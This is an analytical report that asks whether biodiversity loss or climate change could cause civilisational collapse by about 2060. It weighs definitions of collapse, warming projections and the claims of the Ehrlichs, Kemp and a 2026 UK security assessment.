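# Could biodiversity loss or climate change cause civilisational collapse within decades?

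## What collapse means and how it could come about

Nearly everything people eat comes from crops and livestock, which depend on soil organisms, pollinating insects, forests that steady the flow of rivers, and weather regular enough to plant by. People are depleting other living things and heating the climate. Some scientists and official bodies warn that the damage could bring down modern societies within decades, while others expect a great deal of harm but no collapse.

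The two camps disagree about the evidence and about what "collapse" means. If one reader takes it to mean that several fragile states fall apart, and another that the world's great cities stand empty, they can read the same studies, give opposite answers and both be right.

### Grades of collapse

*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) says a society has collapsed when it can no longer maintain the essential functions of government, above all security, the rule of law and the supply of basics such as food and water. This definition does not directly depend on deaths or economic output.

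They then distinguish three grades of collapse. In a local collapse, vulnerable places break down while civilisation elsewhere largely adapts. They suggest the Syrian civil war as an example. Climate models indicate that human-caused warming made the kind of drought that preceded the war more than twice as likely, though Steel and colleagues add that political conflict and incompetent government may also have been crucial. In a "broken world", a phrase they take from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, cities and whole countries collapse across much of the globe, and the surviving governments face lasting shortages of food and water. In a global collapse, people have abandoned virtually all large cities, no working nation states remain and the world's population has dropped significantly.

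Warnings of civilisational collapse are about a lasting loss, across much of the world, of societies' capacity to keep order and provide food and water. Local collapse, however terrible to live through, does not meet this definition. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s, but the rest of the world kept functioning.

Steel and colleagues see the grades as stages of one process, in which the surviving states weaken until further climate damage makes them collapse too. This might take a century or more. They concede that historians and archaeologists have studied only local collapses, so any account of how these would spread is "inevitably somewhat speculative".

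*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a relatively rapid and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity. A decline that took 120 years might therefore count as collapse under Steel and colleagues' definition but not under this one. The paper separately defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, now about two billion people, within years or decades, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. It calls a 10% loss "decimation". Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds are partly arbitrary, and use 25% to mark a loss without precedent, unlike 10%.

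Mass death and political breakdown can each happen without the other. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years, but the kings of England and France kept collecting taxes. So a forecast of how many people will die is not enough to predict whether a society will collapse.

In this report, "likely" means a better than even chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses a higher threshold of 66%. A 5% chance of civilisational collapse would be an appalling risk, but it would not make collapse likely. "Within decades" means by about 2060.

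By 2100 the world will be hotter than in 2060, ice sheets and forests will have had longer to respond, and local collapses will have had more time to join up. Plant breeders and engineers will also have had longer to find solutions. Forecasts for 2100 are much less reliable, because it is about as far away as 1952, when the short-strawed wheats that later multiplied Asian harvests had not yet reached farmers. Ruling out collapse by 2060 therefore does not rule it out by 2100, and a forecast of collapse by 2100 would give little reason to expect it by 2060.

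### Ecosystem collapse is a different thing

An ecosystem collapses when it loses its essential structure or functions, possibly irreversibly. Warm-water coral reefs are the most imminent large example. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), they have already passed their tipping point, the threshold beyond which a system shifts to a different state and does not readily return, and may functionally collapse within a decade. Their collapse would be worldwide and disastrous for the people who fish the reefs, but whether it would bring down even one state is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

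"Biodiversity loss" is also ambiguous. People use it to mean the extinction of species, a fall in the number of individuals, or the shrinking of an ecosystem's area, and these can happen separately. Cod off Newfoundland became so scarce that Canada closed the fishery in 1992, yet the species survived. A plant that grows on only one hillside can go extinct without affecting anyone's food supply.

Food production usually depends more on how many organisms there are and how much area they cover than on the number of species. An ecosystem service, meaning a benefit that people get from living systems, such as pollination or pest control, depends on how many organisms are providing it near a given field this year. Extinction, however, is permanent. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports a warning from the United Nations Environment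 Programme (UNEP) that if the world overheats and then cools, extinct species will not come back and collapsed ecosystems will not easily reassemble.

### From damage to state failure

Any prediction that ecological damage will cause collapse relies, openly or not, on a dependency chain, which is a sequence of causes that runs from the damage, through food, water or health, to the breakdown of societies. The Global Challenges Foundation gives one for reefs, in which coral bleaching reduces fish stocks, then catches, then incomes, and leads to hunger and migration. In the general version for farming, damage causes the loss of an ecosystem service, which lowers yield per hectare and then total production. People can then get less food, which leads to unrest and then state failure.

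Species loss need not lead to the collapse of a state, because other factors can weaken each step in between. Where several species do the same job (functional redundancy), losing one changes little. Farmers who lose a service can often buy a replacement, such as hired beehives in place of wild bees. They can also offset lower yields by planting more land, though this destroys more habitat. Stored grain or imports can prevent shortages after a poor harvest. Hungry people do not always riot, and riots more often change a government or its policies than destroy the state.

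Most of these remedies cost money, so losing a service that would only inconvenience a farmer in France can ruin one in Burkina Faso. This is one reason why local collapse is much easier to imagine than civilisational collapse.

The number of links in the chain matters a great deal. If, for illustration, each of the six links had a 70% chance of passing the damage on, the whole chain would run to its end about 12% of the time. Warming can skip the first two links, since heat and drought cut yields without any ecosystem service failing first. The remaining four would run to the end about 24% of the time. Even then, only one state would have failed, and civilisational collapse requires many to fail.

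The multiplication assumes that the links are independent, which is not quite true. A drought that hits several breadbaskets (regions that grow a large share of the world's traded staple crops) in one year shrinks harvests, drains stores and tempts exporting countries to ban sales at the same time, so storage and trade fail just when people need them. Steel and colleagues think export bans are one way trouble could spread, and this is a fair concern.

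### Where the calories come from

Wheat, rice, maize and soya are by far the most important food crops. Wheat and rice each supply a little under a fifth of the calories that people eat worldwide. Maize directly supplies roughly a twentieth and soya rather less, mostly as cooking oil, but they are also the main feed for livestock. Including what people eat indirectly through animals, the four crops are usually estimated to supply around two-thirds of calories.

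Livestock eat more than a third of the calories in the world's crops and provide about a tenth of those calories as meat, milk and eggs. In principle, this makes feed a very large emergency food reserve, if governments or prices could redirect it in time. Fruit, vegetables and nuts, by contrast, supply few calories but much of the vitamin A, vitamin C and folate in people's diets.

### A test for each dependency

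The claim that food "depends on" bees, or soil, or a stable climate is nearly always true and does not say much. What matters is whether a dependency is essential, meaning that its loss would sharply cut the world's calories faster than anyone could replace it. Five questions sort this out:

1. How many calories would the world lose if the thing vanished?
2. Which nutrients would it lose?
3. How fast would the loss come?
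4. What could take its place, and at what cost?
5. How likely is the loss within decades?

Calorie shortages and micronutrient deficiencies need separate answers because their harms differ. A calorie shortage can kill people and destabilise governments within months. Micronutrient deficiency, a lack of vitamins or minerals that can occur even when people eat enough calories, blinds and weakens people and kills many of them, but slowly, and governments have survived it for generations.

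The same loss of food production can be manageable or catastrophic, depending on how fast it happens. Anderson cites a UNEP figure that food production would fall 14% by 2050 in a high-emissions future. Spread evenly, that is about 0.6% a year, which is less than the increase of around 1% a year that farmers have been achieving in staple yields. A 14% fall in a single season would be far worse than any one-year drop since global records began in 1961.

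Answering only the first question can mislead. Plants and plankton make the oxygen that everyone breathes, but the air already holds enough for thousands of years, so if they disappeared, people would starve long before they noticed a lack of oxygen. The fifth question helps avoid another common mistake, which is treating an upper limit as a forecast. A study of what would happen if every pollinator disappeared gives an upper limit on the damage, since hardly anyone expects to lose them all.

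### How much warming, and by when

By 2025, human activity had warmed the planet 1.37°C above its 1850–1900 average, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). This warming is increasing by 0.27°C a decade, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. Temperatures vary from year to year, and 2024 was 1.55°C above the same average. If the current rate continued, human-caused warming would pass 2°C shortly before 2050 and reach about 2.3°C in 2060.

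Climate modellers have just replaced the scenarios they use for longer projections. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the seven new ones through a simple climate model. In the medium scenario, where climate policy stays as it was in 2025, warming passes 2°C around 2050, much as it does in the straight-line projection. In the lowest, warming peaks near 1.8°C in mid-century. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of that agency's October assessment, gives a similar peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C for the fastest cuts still possible. Those cuts would lower emissions by 45% by 2035, whereas countries' present pledges would lower them by 11 to 15%.

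So warming in 2050 is only two or three tenths of a degree lower with the fastest emissions cuts than under current policies, but by 2100 the gap is more than a degree. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) and the UNEP figures in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) agree closely with Hausfather's projections of warming under current policies.

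| What governments do | Warming in 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back existing policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) | Hausfather |
| Keep current policies | 2.7°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| Keep current policies | 2.8°C | Al-Monitor, on UNEP |
| Keep current policies | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9°C) | Hausfather |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| Keep every promise, net zero included | 1.9°C | Climate Action Tracker |
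| Cut as fast as looks plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5°C) | Hausfather |

The highest emissions scenarios now project much less warming than they used to. In the previous three generations, they all reached 4.6 to 4.9°C in 2100. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, now judge the emissions behind the latest of these implausible, given cheap renewables, climate policy and recent trends. This affects how to read older work on collapse, much of which relied on those scenarios. In 2022 Steel and colleagues argued that the highest pathway was still close to observations, but that argument is weaker now.

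Warming could exceed 3.3°C, however, because that is a middle estimate and the climate could prove more sensitive than the models' average. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that the future may fall outside them. They also assume in every scenario that climate change does no damage to the economies producing the emissions, which is least plausible in the hottest scenarios.

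Kemp and colleagues call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme climate change". Under current policies, the middle estimates are just below 3°C, so the chance of reaching it this century is probably slightly less than 50%. If the present trend continued, warming would still be about 0.7°C below that threshold in 2060.

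## The view that collapse is likely

Warming will probably still be well below 3°C in 2060, so anyone who expects collapse before then must argue from more than temperature. Writers who expect it argue in four steps: humanity uses resources faster than the Earth renews them, the damage causes further damage, governments respond too late, and a closely connected world would fail everywhere at once.

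The best-known proponents of this view are Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford butterfly biologist who died in March 2026, and his wife and co-author Anne. Their paper *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?* (2013) is the fullest short version of the case.

### Using more than the Earth renews

The usual measure here is the ecological footprint, which adds up the land and sea that supply people's crops, meat, timber and fish, the land under their buildings, and the forest that would be needed to absorb their carbon dioxide. Dividing this total by the planet's productive area gives the number of Earths people are using. Ehrlich and Ehrlich put the 2013 figure at about one and a half, and thought it would take four or five more planets for everyone to consume as much as Americans do.

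Bradshaw, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future*, report that humanity's consumption rose from 73% of the Earth's regenerative capacity in 1960 to 170% in 2016. They argue that fossil fuels allowed people to consume more than the Earth regenerates for decades while living standards rose. Fossil fuels supply 85% of commercial energy and 65% of fibres, and countries such as the United States and China burn about three units of fossil energy for every unit of food energy they produce. Bradshaw and colleagues call this an "ecological Ponzi scheme", after the fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money.

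The 170% figure is less informative than it looks. Carbon makes up around 60% of the footprint, and the remainder fits within one Earth, as Linus Blomqvist and colleagues pointed out in 2013. Most of the overshoot therefore comes from people emitting more carbon dioxide than land and sea absorb, which the warming projections already cover. The method also counts whatever a field yields as that field's capacity, so cropland can never show a deficit, and the figure misses real problems such as soil erosion and falling water tables.

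### Damage that feeds on itself

The Ehrlichs' most famous argument, from their 1981 book *Extinction*, compares species to the rivets in a plane's wing. A passenger about to board a jet sees a man prying rivets out of the wing. The man says not to worry, because he has already taken out plenty and the wing has not fallen off. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why is a butterfly like a steel rivet?*, Paul Ehrlich conceded that nobody could prove that losing the snail darter, a small American fish, would make an ecosystem collapse, or that losing one rivet would make a plane crash, but he argued that the losses were dangerous because they were adding up.

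*On the Precipice* (1981), The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, called the comparison "laughable". That is too harsh, because the comparison makes the sound point that a long run of harmless losses does not show the next one to be harmless. But it cannot show how many rivets the wing can spare, or whether ecosystems resemble wings, and experiments on this have given mixed results.

Bradshaw and colleagues report that recorded vertebrate extinctions are running at more than 15 times the natural background rate, and that perhaps a million species, out of 7 to 10 million, face extinction. They also report that monitored vertebrate populations have shrunk by an average of 68% in five decades. This figure averages the percentage change in each population, so a few that have crashed make the average decline much larger, and it does not mean that two-thirds of wild animals have gone. They write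 that the world has kept less than 15% of the wetlands it had 300 years ago, but a 2023 reconstruction of the history of drainage by Etienne Fluet-Chouinard and colleagues estimated that it has lost only about a fifth.

The claim that damage breeds damage rests on two kinds of loop:

- In farming, clearing land and burning fuel destroys the pollination, pest control and steady climate that crops need. If yields then fall, farmers clear more land. Ehrlich and Ehrlich add an awkward twist, which is that farmers rely on fossil fuels for fertiliser, irrigation, crop drying and transport, so the cure for climate change also threatens the food supply if it comes carelessly.
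- In politics, Bradshaw and colleagues expect hardship and mass migration to strengthen extreme movements and weaken cooperation between countries, so that governments become less able to repair the damage that caused the hardship.

Both loops are plausible, but a loop can add to the damage without making it grow forever. If each unit of damage causes a further 0.3 units, which cause 0.09, and so on, the total settles at about 1.4 units. The damage grows without limit only if each unit causes at least one more. Neither the Ehrlichs nor Bradshaw and colleagues estimate how much further damage each unit causes in either loop, though their case for collapse depends on it.

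### Governments that act too late

Ehrlich and Ehrlich think people are badly equipped to deal with slow threats. Evolution favoured ancestors who noticed a moving leopard and treated the landscape behind it as fixed. Societies have often made sacrifices to defeat an attacking enemy, but seldom to prevent a danger that grows a little each year and will mostly hurt people not yet born. The costs of acting also come before the benefits, and companies that sell coal, oil and gas have paid to confuse the public.

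Governments met none of the 20 biodiversity targets they had set for 2020, as Bradshaw and colleagues note. In 2013 the Ehrlichs listed a peak in global emissions by 2020 among the steps essential to avoiding collapse, but fossil fuel emissions set another record in 2025.

Action that comes too late to prevent serious harm might still prevent collapse. The response to climate change has been slow, but it has already helped to make the highest emissions scenarios implausible. The Ehrlichs themselves cite the fall of Europe's communist governments in 1989 as proof that societies can change quickly and with little warning.

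### A connected world that fails together

When earlier societies broke down, others carried on. The Ehrlichs argue that this protection has gone, because almost everybody now belongs to one interconnected civilisation.

Pablo Servigne, a French agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a Belgian specialist in resilience, develop this step in detail in *How Everything Can Collapse* (published in French in 2015). They coined the word "collapsology" for the study of collapse. They compare civilisation to a car that is accelerating as its fuel runs low and has begun to leave the road. Its steering is locked because everyone's food, jobs and savings depend on the fuels and growth that are doing the damage. They argue that civilisation is also becoming more fragile, because banks, power grids and supply chains with little slack all depend on one another. A failure in any of them could spread to the rest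 before the worst effects of climate change arrived.

Some people who think collapse is likely use the definition of Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister. He says that a society has collapsed when legally regulated services can no longer provide most people with water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost. This is close to the definition of civilisational collapse used in this report, and a recession or a change of government would fall far short of it.

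Connections between countries can relieve a shock as well as spread it, as when a country with a failed harvest imports grain. In 2020 governments shut down much of the world economy within weeks, about as severe a test of supply chains as peacetime offers, and farmers still harvested a record cereal crop. That is only modest reassurance, because the pandemic barely affected the harvest itself, and a shock that directly reduced harvests would be a harder test.

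### The 1972 model and the data since

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expressed much of this argument in equations. Their computer model, World3, tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, and included delays between causes and effects. In the standard run, resources become more expensive to extract, which takes up more and more capital. Industrial output falls, farms lose their machinery and fertiliser, and population later declines.

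Ehrlich and Ehrlich say that such warnings look increasingly to be "on the right track", and several later checks seem to agree:

- Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that three decades of data had followed the standard run closely.
- Gaya Herrington, a Dutch analyst, compared newer data with four of the model's scenarios in 2021. Two fitted best. One doubles the resources and ends in collapse through pollution, while the other assumes very rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline.
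- Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to recent data in 2023 and got the standard run again, with higher peaks that came a few years later.

These results are weaker evidence than they sound. The scenarios are similar during growth and diverge only around the turning point, so a good match with the growth years is little evidence of what follows. Herrington acknowledged this, and could not tell the collapse scenario from the milder one. World3 also treats the world as a single place, without countries, prices or governments, so it can show population and output falling but not governments failing.

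### Dates and odds

Few of these writers commit to a date, and only one pair calculates a probability. Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, put the chance that civilisation survives without a catastrophic collapse below 10%. Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, is the most categorical. In *Deep adaptation* (2018), he invited readers to rethink their lives in the face of "inevitable near term social collapse due to climate change".

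| Source | Expected outcome | Timing | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and Ehrlich | Global collapse | This century | Chance of avoiding it "seems small" |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Mass extinction, upheaval, resource conflicts | This century | None given |
| Servigne and Stevens | End of industrial civilisation | Within present generations | No figure |
| Bendell | Collapse of societies | "Near term" | Inevitable |
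| Bologna and Aquino | Collapse of population | 2 to 4 decades | Over 90% |

Cochet went further than the book he helped to inspire, writing in the newspaper *Libération* in 2017 that collapse was possible from 2020, probable by 2025 and certain by about 2030.

The Ehrlichs give odds for a future collapse that they say "does not require a careful definition". Those odds include a collapse set off by a small nuclear war, which they regard as the quickest and surest route. Part of the probability therefore comes from the risk of nuclear war, though they think that shortages of food and water could help to start one. They believe humanity has the means to avoid collapse but doubt whether it will use them.

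Bologna and Aquino's 90% figure deserves very little weight. It comes from two linked models. In one, population and forest shrink together as people cut down trees. In the other, technology advances at random, and civilisation counts as safe only if it learns to capture energy on the scale of a star's whole output before the forests run too low. Few people would accept this as the test of survival. The model also holds the rate of deforestation constant, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports that net forest loss has fallen from nearly 11 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 4 million in the past decade, or 0.1% of the world's forest each year.

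Bendell published his paper himself after an academic journal rejected it. People have since downloaded it more than 450,000 times, according to Scientists' Warning's *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020), a critique by three young climate researchers and activists. Much of his case rested on runaway Arctic warming and a large release of methane from the seabed, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers very unlikely to alter the course of warming this century. In his 2020 revision, Bendell qualified his claim that collapse was inevitable with the words "what I believe to be". He has also said in notes on the critique, on the Lifeworth website, that people can prepare for collapse without sharing his certainty. But in his 2023 book *Breaking Together*, he argues that the collapse of modern societies has already begun.

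### The famines that did not come

Paul Ehrlich had made firm predictions before. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to a critic at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, the Ehrlichs' *The End of Affluence* (1974) raised the forecast to a billion deaths by the mid-1980s. Famine killed a few million people in the 1970s. Reason's *Seven Billion People Today* reports that the world's death rate fell from 13 per thousand people when Ehrlich wrote to 9 per thousand some four decades later.

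In *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided* (2013), Michael Kelly, a Cambridge engineer, argues that ingenuity has repeatedly averted predicted shortages just as they were due. His examples are Thomas Malthus's warning about food in 1798, William Stanley Jevons's about coal in the 1860s, and recent warnings about oil. He expected the same to happen again.

Kelly's forecasts should lower confidence in the rule. He endorsed a projection that temperatures would fall until 2030, but the world has since had its hottest years on record. He also predicted that solar power would take about 20 years to compete with fossil fuels, and it took less than ten in much of the world. Repeated false alarms are a good reason to distrust the people who raised them and their methods, but they are weak evidence that no alarm can be true. If a warning about the whole of civilisation had come true,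 nobody would be here to list it.

In their reply to Kelly, *Future collapse* (2013), the Ehrlichs did not accept that they had been wrong. They pointed out that about 850 million people were seriously undernourished, compared with a total world population of about a billion in Malthus's day. The UN's estimate for 2024 was lower, at about 670 million, or 8% of a larger population. The Ehrlichs also repeated a prediction of 50 million environmental refugees by 2020, which has not held up well. Weather disasters did cause some 30 million displacements that year, but these were within countries, and many were short evacuations.

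Their better reply is that the harvests of the past 60 years depended partly on depleting natural resources. Farmers pumped groundwater faster than rain refilled it, wore down soils and turned natural gas into fertiliser. Ehrlich and Ehrlich note that the roughly 15% of farmland that is irrigated produces about 40% of the world's grain, and that many key regions are overpumping their aquifers. On this view, the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb* have been postponed, not prevented.

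The reply has some force, because people can prosper by using up a store until it runs out. But it makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove unless someone says how large each store is, how fast people are using it up and what could replace it. Fossil fuel will not run out within decades. Kelly cites an estimate that people had burned only about 10% of the accessible reserves, and the Ehrlichs themselves worry that people will burn too much of the rest. Groundwater can run out, but one aquifer at a time, which suggests local collapse more than worldwide collapse. Soil erodes over decades or centuries, which gives farmers time to respond, though many have not.

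In 2013 the Ehrlichs quoted a target of raising food production 70% by 2050. The FAO had measured that rise from about 2006, so meeting it requires growth of 1.2% a year. The FAO later lowered the target to 60%, or 1.1% a year, and staple yields have been growing at around 1%. Less waste, less grain-fed meat or some extra farmland could cover this small shortfall, if climate change doesn't stop yields from growing.

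## The view that collapse cannot be ruled out

The Ehrlichs think collapse is the likely outcome. Other researchers and officials claim only that nobody has shown collapse to be unlikely enough to ignore. Part of their argument is that a 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed a quarter of humanity would mean an expected toll of about 20 million deaths. Their claim is easier to defend than the Ehrlichs', but it is compatible with either a 0.1% or a 30% chance of collapse, so it gives much less guidance about what to expect.

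### Four reasons for concern

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues begin by noting that changes in climate helped to bring down or transform many earlier societies and played a part in each of the Earth's five mass extinctions. Carbon is now entering the air faster than at any time in the geological record. Cities and large-scale farming developed in the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years.

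The human examples support only a cautious conclusion. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes the Maya city of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble but broke down during the other, when war and inequality had already weakened it.

Climate change could also set off other catastrophes, such as an epidemic or a war between great powers. Kemp and colleagues imagine "warm wars" over shrinking carbon budgets, or over one country's attempt to cool the planet. But so far the evidence linking climate to conflict mostly concerns places with weak governments or existing ethnic divisions.

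The most important reason not to rule out collapse within decades is that many systems could fail at once. Lost harvests, water shortages and economic damage could build up until trouble in one country spreads to others, as it did in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Kemp and colleagues project that by about 2070 some 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in already fragile states.

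That projection is too high for the path the world is now on. It assumes rapid population growth and 2.8°C of warming by around 2070, but under current policies that much warming would come closer to 2100. Such heat also does not by itself drive everyone out of a place, since more than a million people already live in Niamey, the capital of Niger, which is about that hot. The financial crisis ruined banks and toppled governments, but it did not destroy any state.

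Lastly, a hotter world might fail to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, because it stays harmless until something else goes wrong. Their example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a disaster stopped the spraying, decades of postponed warming would arrive within years. This is a good reason to fear a combination of disasters, but it adds little to the chance that climate change alone will cause collapse.

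### How the breakdown would happen

Steel and colleagues sort the possibilities by mechanism instead:

- **Direct impact.** Drought, heat, floods and rising seas ruin farming and water supplies, perhaps after the climate passes a tipping point.
- **Socio-climate feedback.** Shortages cause political conflict, which makes governments worse at adapting and leads them to ban food exports or go to war, so the trouble spreads.
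- **Vulnerability to outside shocks.** Climate damage weakens societies until a war or pandemic that they could otherwise have survived brings them down.

Historians and archaeologists have found that climate rarely destroyed past societies by itself, and that most collapses had several causes. Steel and colleagues draw the worrying lesson that the world could collapse under climate damage it was capable of handling. The same evidence is also somewhat reassuring, because it means that competent government and open trade can stop climate damage from leading to collapse. Steel and colleagues admit that people who write about collapse seldom study the societies that coped. When land sank beneath coastal cities, for instance, the inhabitants often built sea defences and stayed.

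They therefore want researchers to study collapse and adaptation together. They conclude that there is "no solid basis at present for dismissing" even the worst outcomes. In 2022 they could support this by pointing out that the two highest emissions pathways allowed for 4°C of warming by the end of the century, but that much warming now looks much less likely.

### Are the worst cases neglected?

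Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues in the same journal with a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They argued that climate research already relied too heavily on extreme futures, because many studies used emissions scenarios that had become implausible. They also worried that dwelling on catastrophe would harm people's mental health and distort policy. Kemp and colleagues answered with *Catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible, and safe to study* (2022).

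The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. As Burgess and his co-authors said, thousands of papers used the highest emissions scenario. Most of those papers estimated one kind of damage, such as lower maize yields, and did not examine whether several kinds together could break a society. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 of which discussed extreme effects or wider breakdown. Fewer than a tenth of the temperatures mentioned in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports are 3°C or higher, although middle estimates put warming under current policies only a little below 3°C in 2100.

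Burgess and his co-authors have turned out to be right about emissions, since climate modellers have dropped the scenario they objected to. Kemp and colleagues put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C at 18%. This looks too high, because the panel's ranges, which Kemp quotes in the 2023 chapter, imply something closer to 10%. On whether frightening people does harm, Kemp and colleagues say that studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have given mixed results.

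### Kemp's later work

In a 2023 chapter, Kemp concludes that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction, a far worse outcome than civilisational collapse. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think that climate change is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, but Kemp argues that they answered easier questions about whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable or large-scale farming impossible. This objection is fair, because a society can fall apart while its land is still fertile.

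Kemp also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether climate change "is" an existential risk, because no single hazard is likely to kill everyone. The chapter's example of an extinction begins in 2075 with 4°C of warming, followed by a cooling scheme, a nuclear war, the scheme's failure, new pandemics and an escaped smallpox virus. Kemp argues that a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same conditions. The scenario shows how disasters could combine, but the full sequence is improbable because it requires so many events.

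In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, Kemp blames collapse mainly on inequality. Small elites take more and more from everyone else, fight among themselves and damage the land, until the society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Ordinary people were sometimes better off afterwards. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves without global trade.

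Kemp told the Guardian in 2025 that "self-termination is most likely", which is closer to the Ehrlichs' position than anything in *Climate Endgame*. But he gave no date, and his prediction covers nuclear war and dangerous technologies as well as ecological damage. Most of the 400 societies were farming states without modern science, transport or public health, so their record is weak evidence of how often industrial states will fail.

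### Treating the planet like an insurer

British rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. In 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and scientists at the University of Exeter proposed that governments manage the Earth in a similar way, which they called "planetary solvency". Governments would decide how much risk of ruin they could accept and limit damage to the Earth accordingly, leaving a wider margin where nobody can estimate a risk well. *Planetary Solvency: Tipping into the wild unknown* (2026) applies this argument to the loss of nature.

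Planning for a one-in-200 loss, as insurers do, is a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be. But insurers can estimate such a loss from long records of claims, and there is no similar record of planet-wide ecosystem failure, so the comparison gives no probability of collapse. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) gives none either, although the foundation ranks ecological collapse among the world's catastrophic risks. It reports that people have crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which scientists consider the Earth safely stable. A planet outside those limits may still be a long way from collapse.

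### The British security assessment

The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) is the best-known official warning of this kind. It states that it is not a scientific report. It assesses a "reasonable worst case", which in British planning means the worst version of a risk that is still plausible. It gives each main judgement a confidence rating and, where possible, a probability from a fixed scale, on which "highly likely" means 80 to 90% and "realistic possibility" means about 40% to just under 50%.

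The analysts have high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. They have low confidence in their judgement that there is a realistic possibility of some starting to collapse from 2030 and others from 2050. They say their high confidence applies to the trend of degradation and its physical effects, not to when collapse will happen.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start | Time to complete | Confidence |
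|---|---|---|---|
| South East Asian coral reefs | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50–1,000 years | Medium |
| Russian boreal forests | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |
| Canadian boreal forests | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |
| South East Asian mangroves | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50–100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

The assessment counts these as six regions, with the reefs and mangroves together. Of the ecosystems given a timescale, only the reefs could finish collapsing by 2060. If collapse began in 2030, a boreal forest would take until at least 2070 and the Amazon until 2100 or later, though people would feel the effects sooner. It is also unclear whether "realistic possibility" describes the real world or only the worst case, which would make the true chance lower.

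The analysts asked 81 experts to vote on which features make an ecosystem important to Britain, but did not consult them about whether or when ecosystems would collapse. Seventy chose the scale of the impact, 45 the effect on people's quality of life, 35 the speed of collapse, 31 stored carbon that could not be recovered by 2050, and 29 intactness. A region had to have at least three of these five features to make the list.

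The seven key judgements concern ecosystems and British security, including migration, conflict and food, and none mentions the end of civilisation. Britain imports 40% of its food, and the analysts think it would be unlikely to maintain food security if ecosystem collapse made other countries compete for supplies. If production collapsed in two or more breadbaskets, they expect global food prices to rise significantly, which might limit Britain's imports and restrict people's diets. That would be a serious crisis, but well short of civilisational collapse. The analysts are also less confident about these security risks than about the ecological trends.

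### The assessment in Parliament

The government had planned to publish the assessment in October 2025 but released it on 20 January 2026, after Ruth Chambers of the environmental think tank Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, the government reportedly held it back because it was "too negative", and The Times found warnings of mass migration and nuclear war in a fuller version. MPs asked to read that version in confidence, and the government refused. In June the nature minister, Mary Creagh, told the Commons that the assessment "does not make predictions or set policy" (Hansard, *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse*, 2026). That description is odd because the assessment gives many probabilities, but it fits the worst-case method.

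Secrecy has made the fuller version sound authoritative, but people who cannot read its warnings cannot check the evidence behind them. The published evidence has at least one weak point. At a hearing in May, recorded in the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026), Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, called the assessment's claims about mass migration to Britain "just plainly wrong". She said they relied on a study of refugees fleeing conflict, which could not show how biodiversity loss affects migration in general. Richard Nugee, a lieutenant general who wrote the Ministry of Defence's climate report, called the assessment "seminal" because intelligence analysts had written it.

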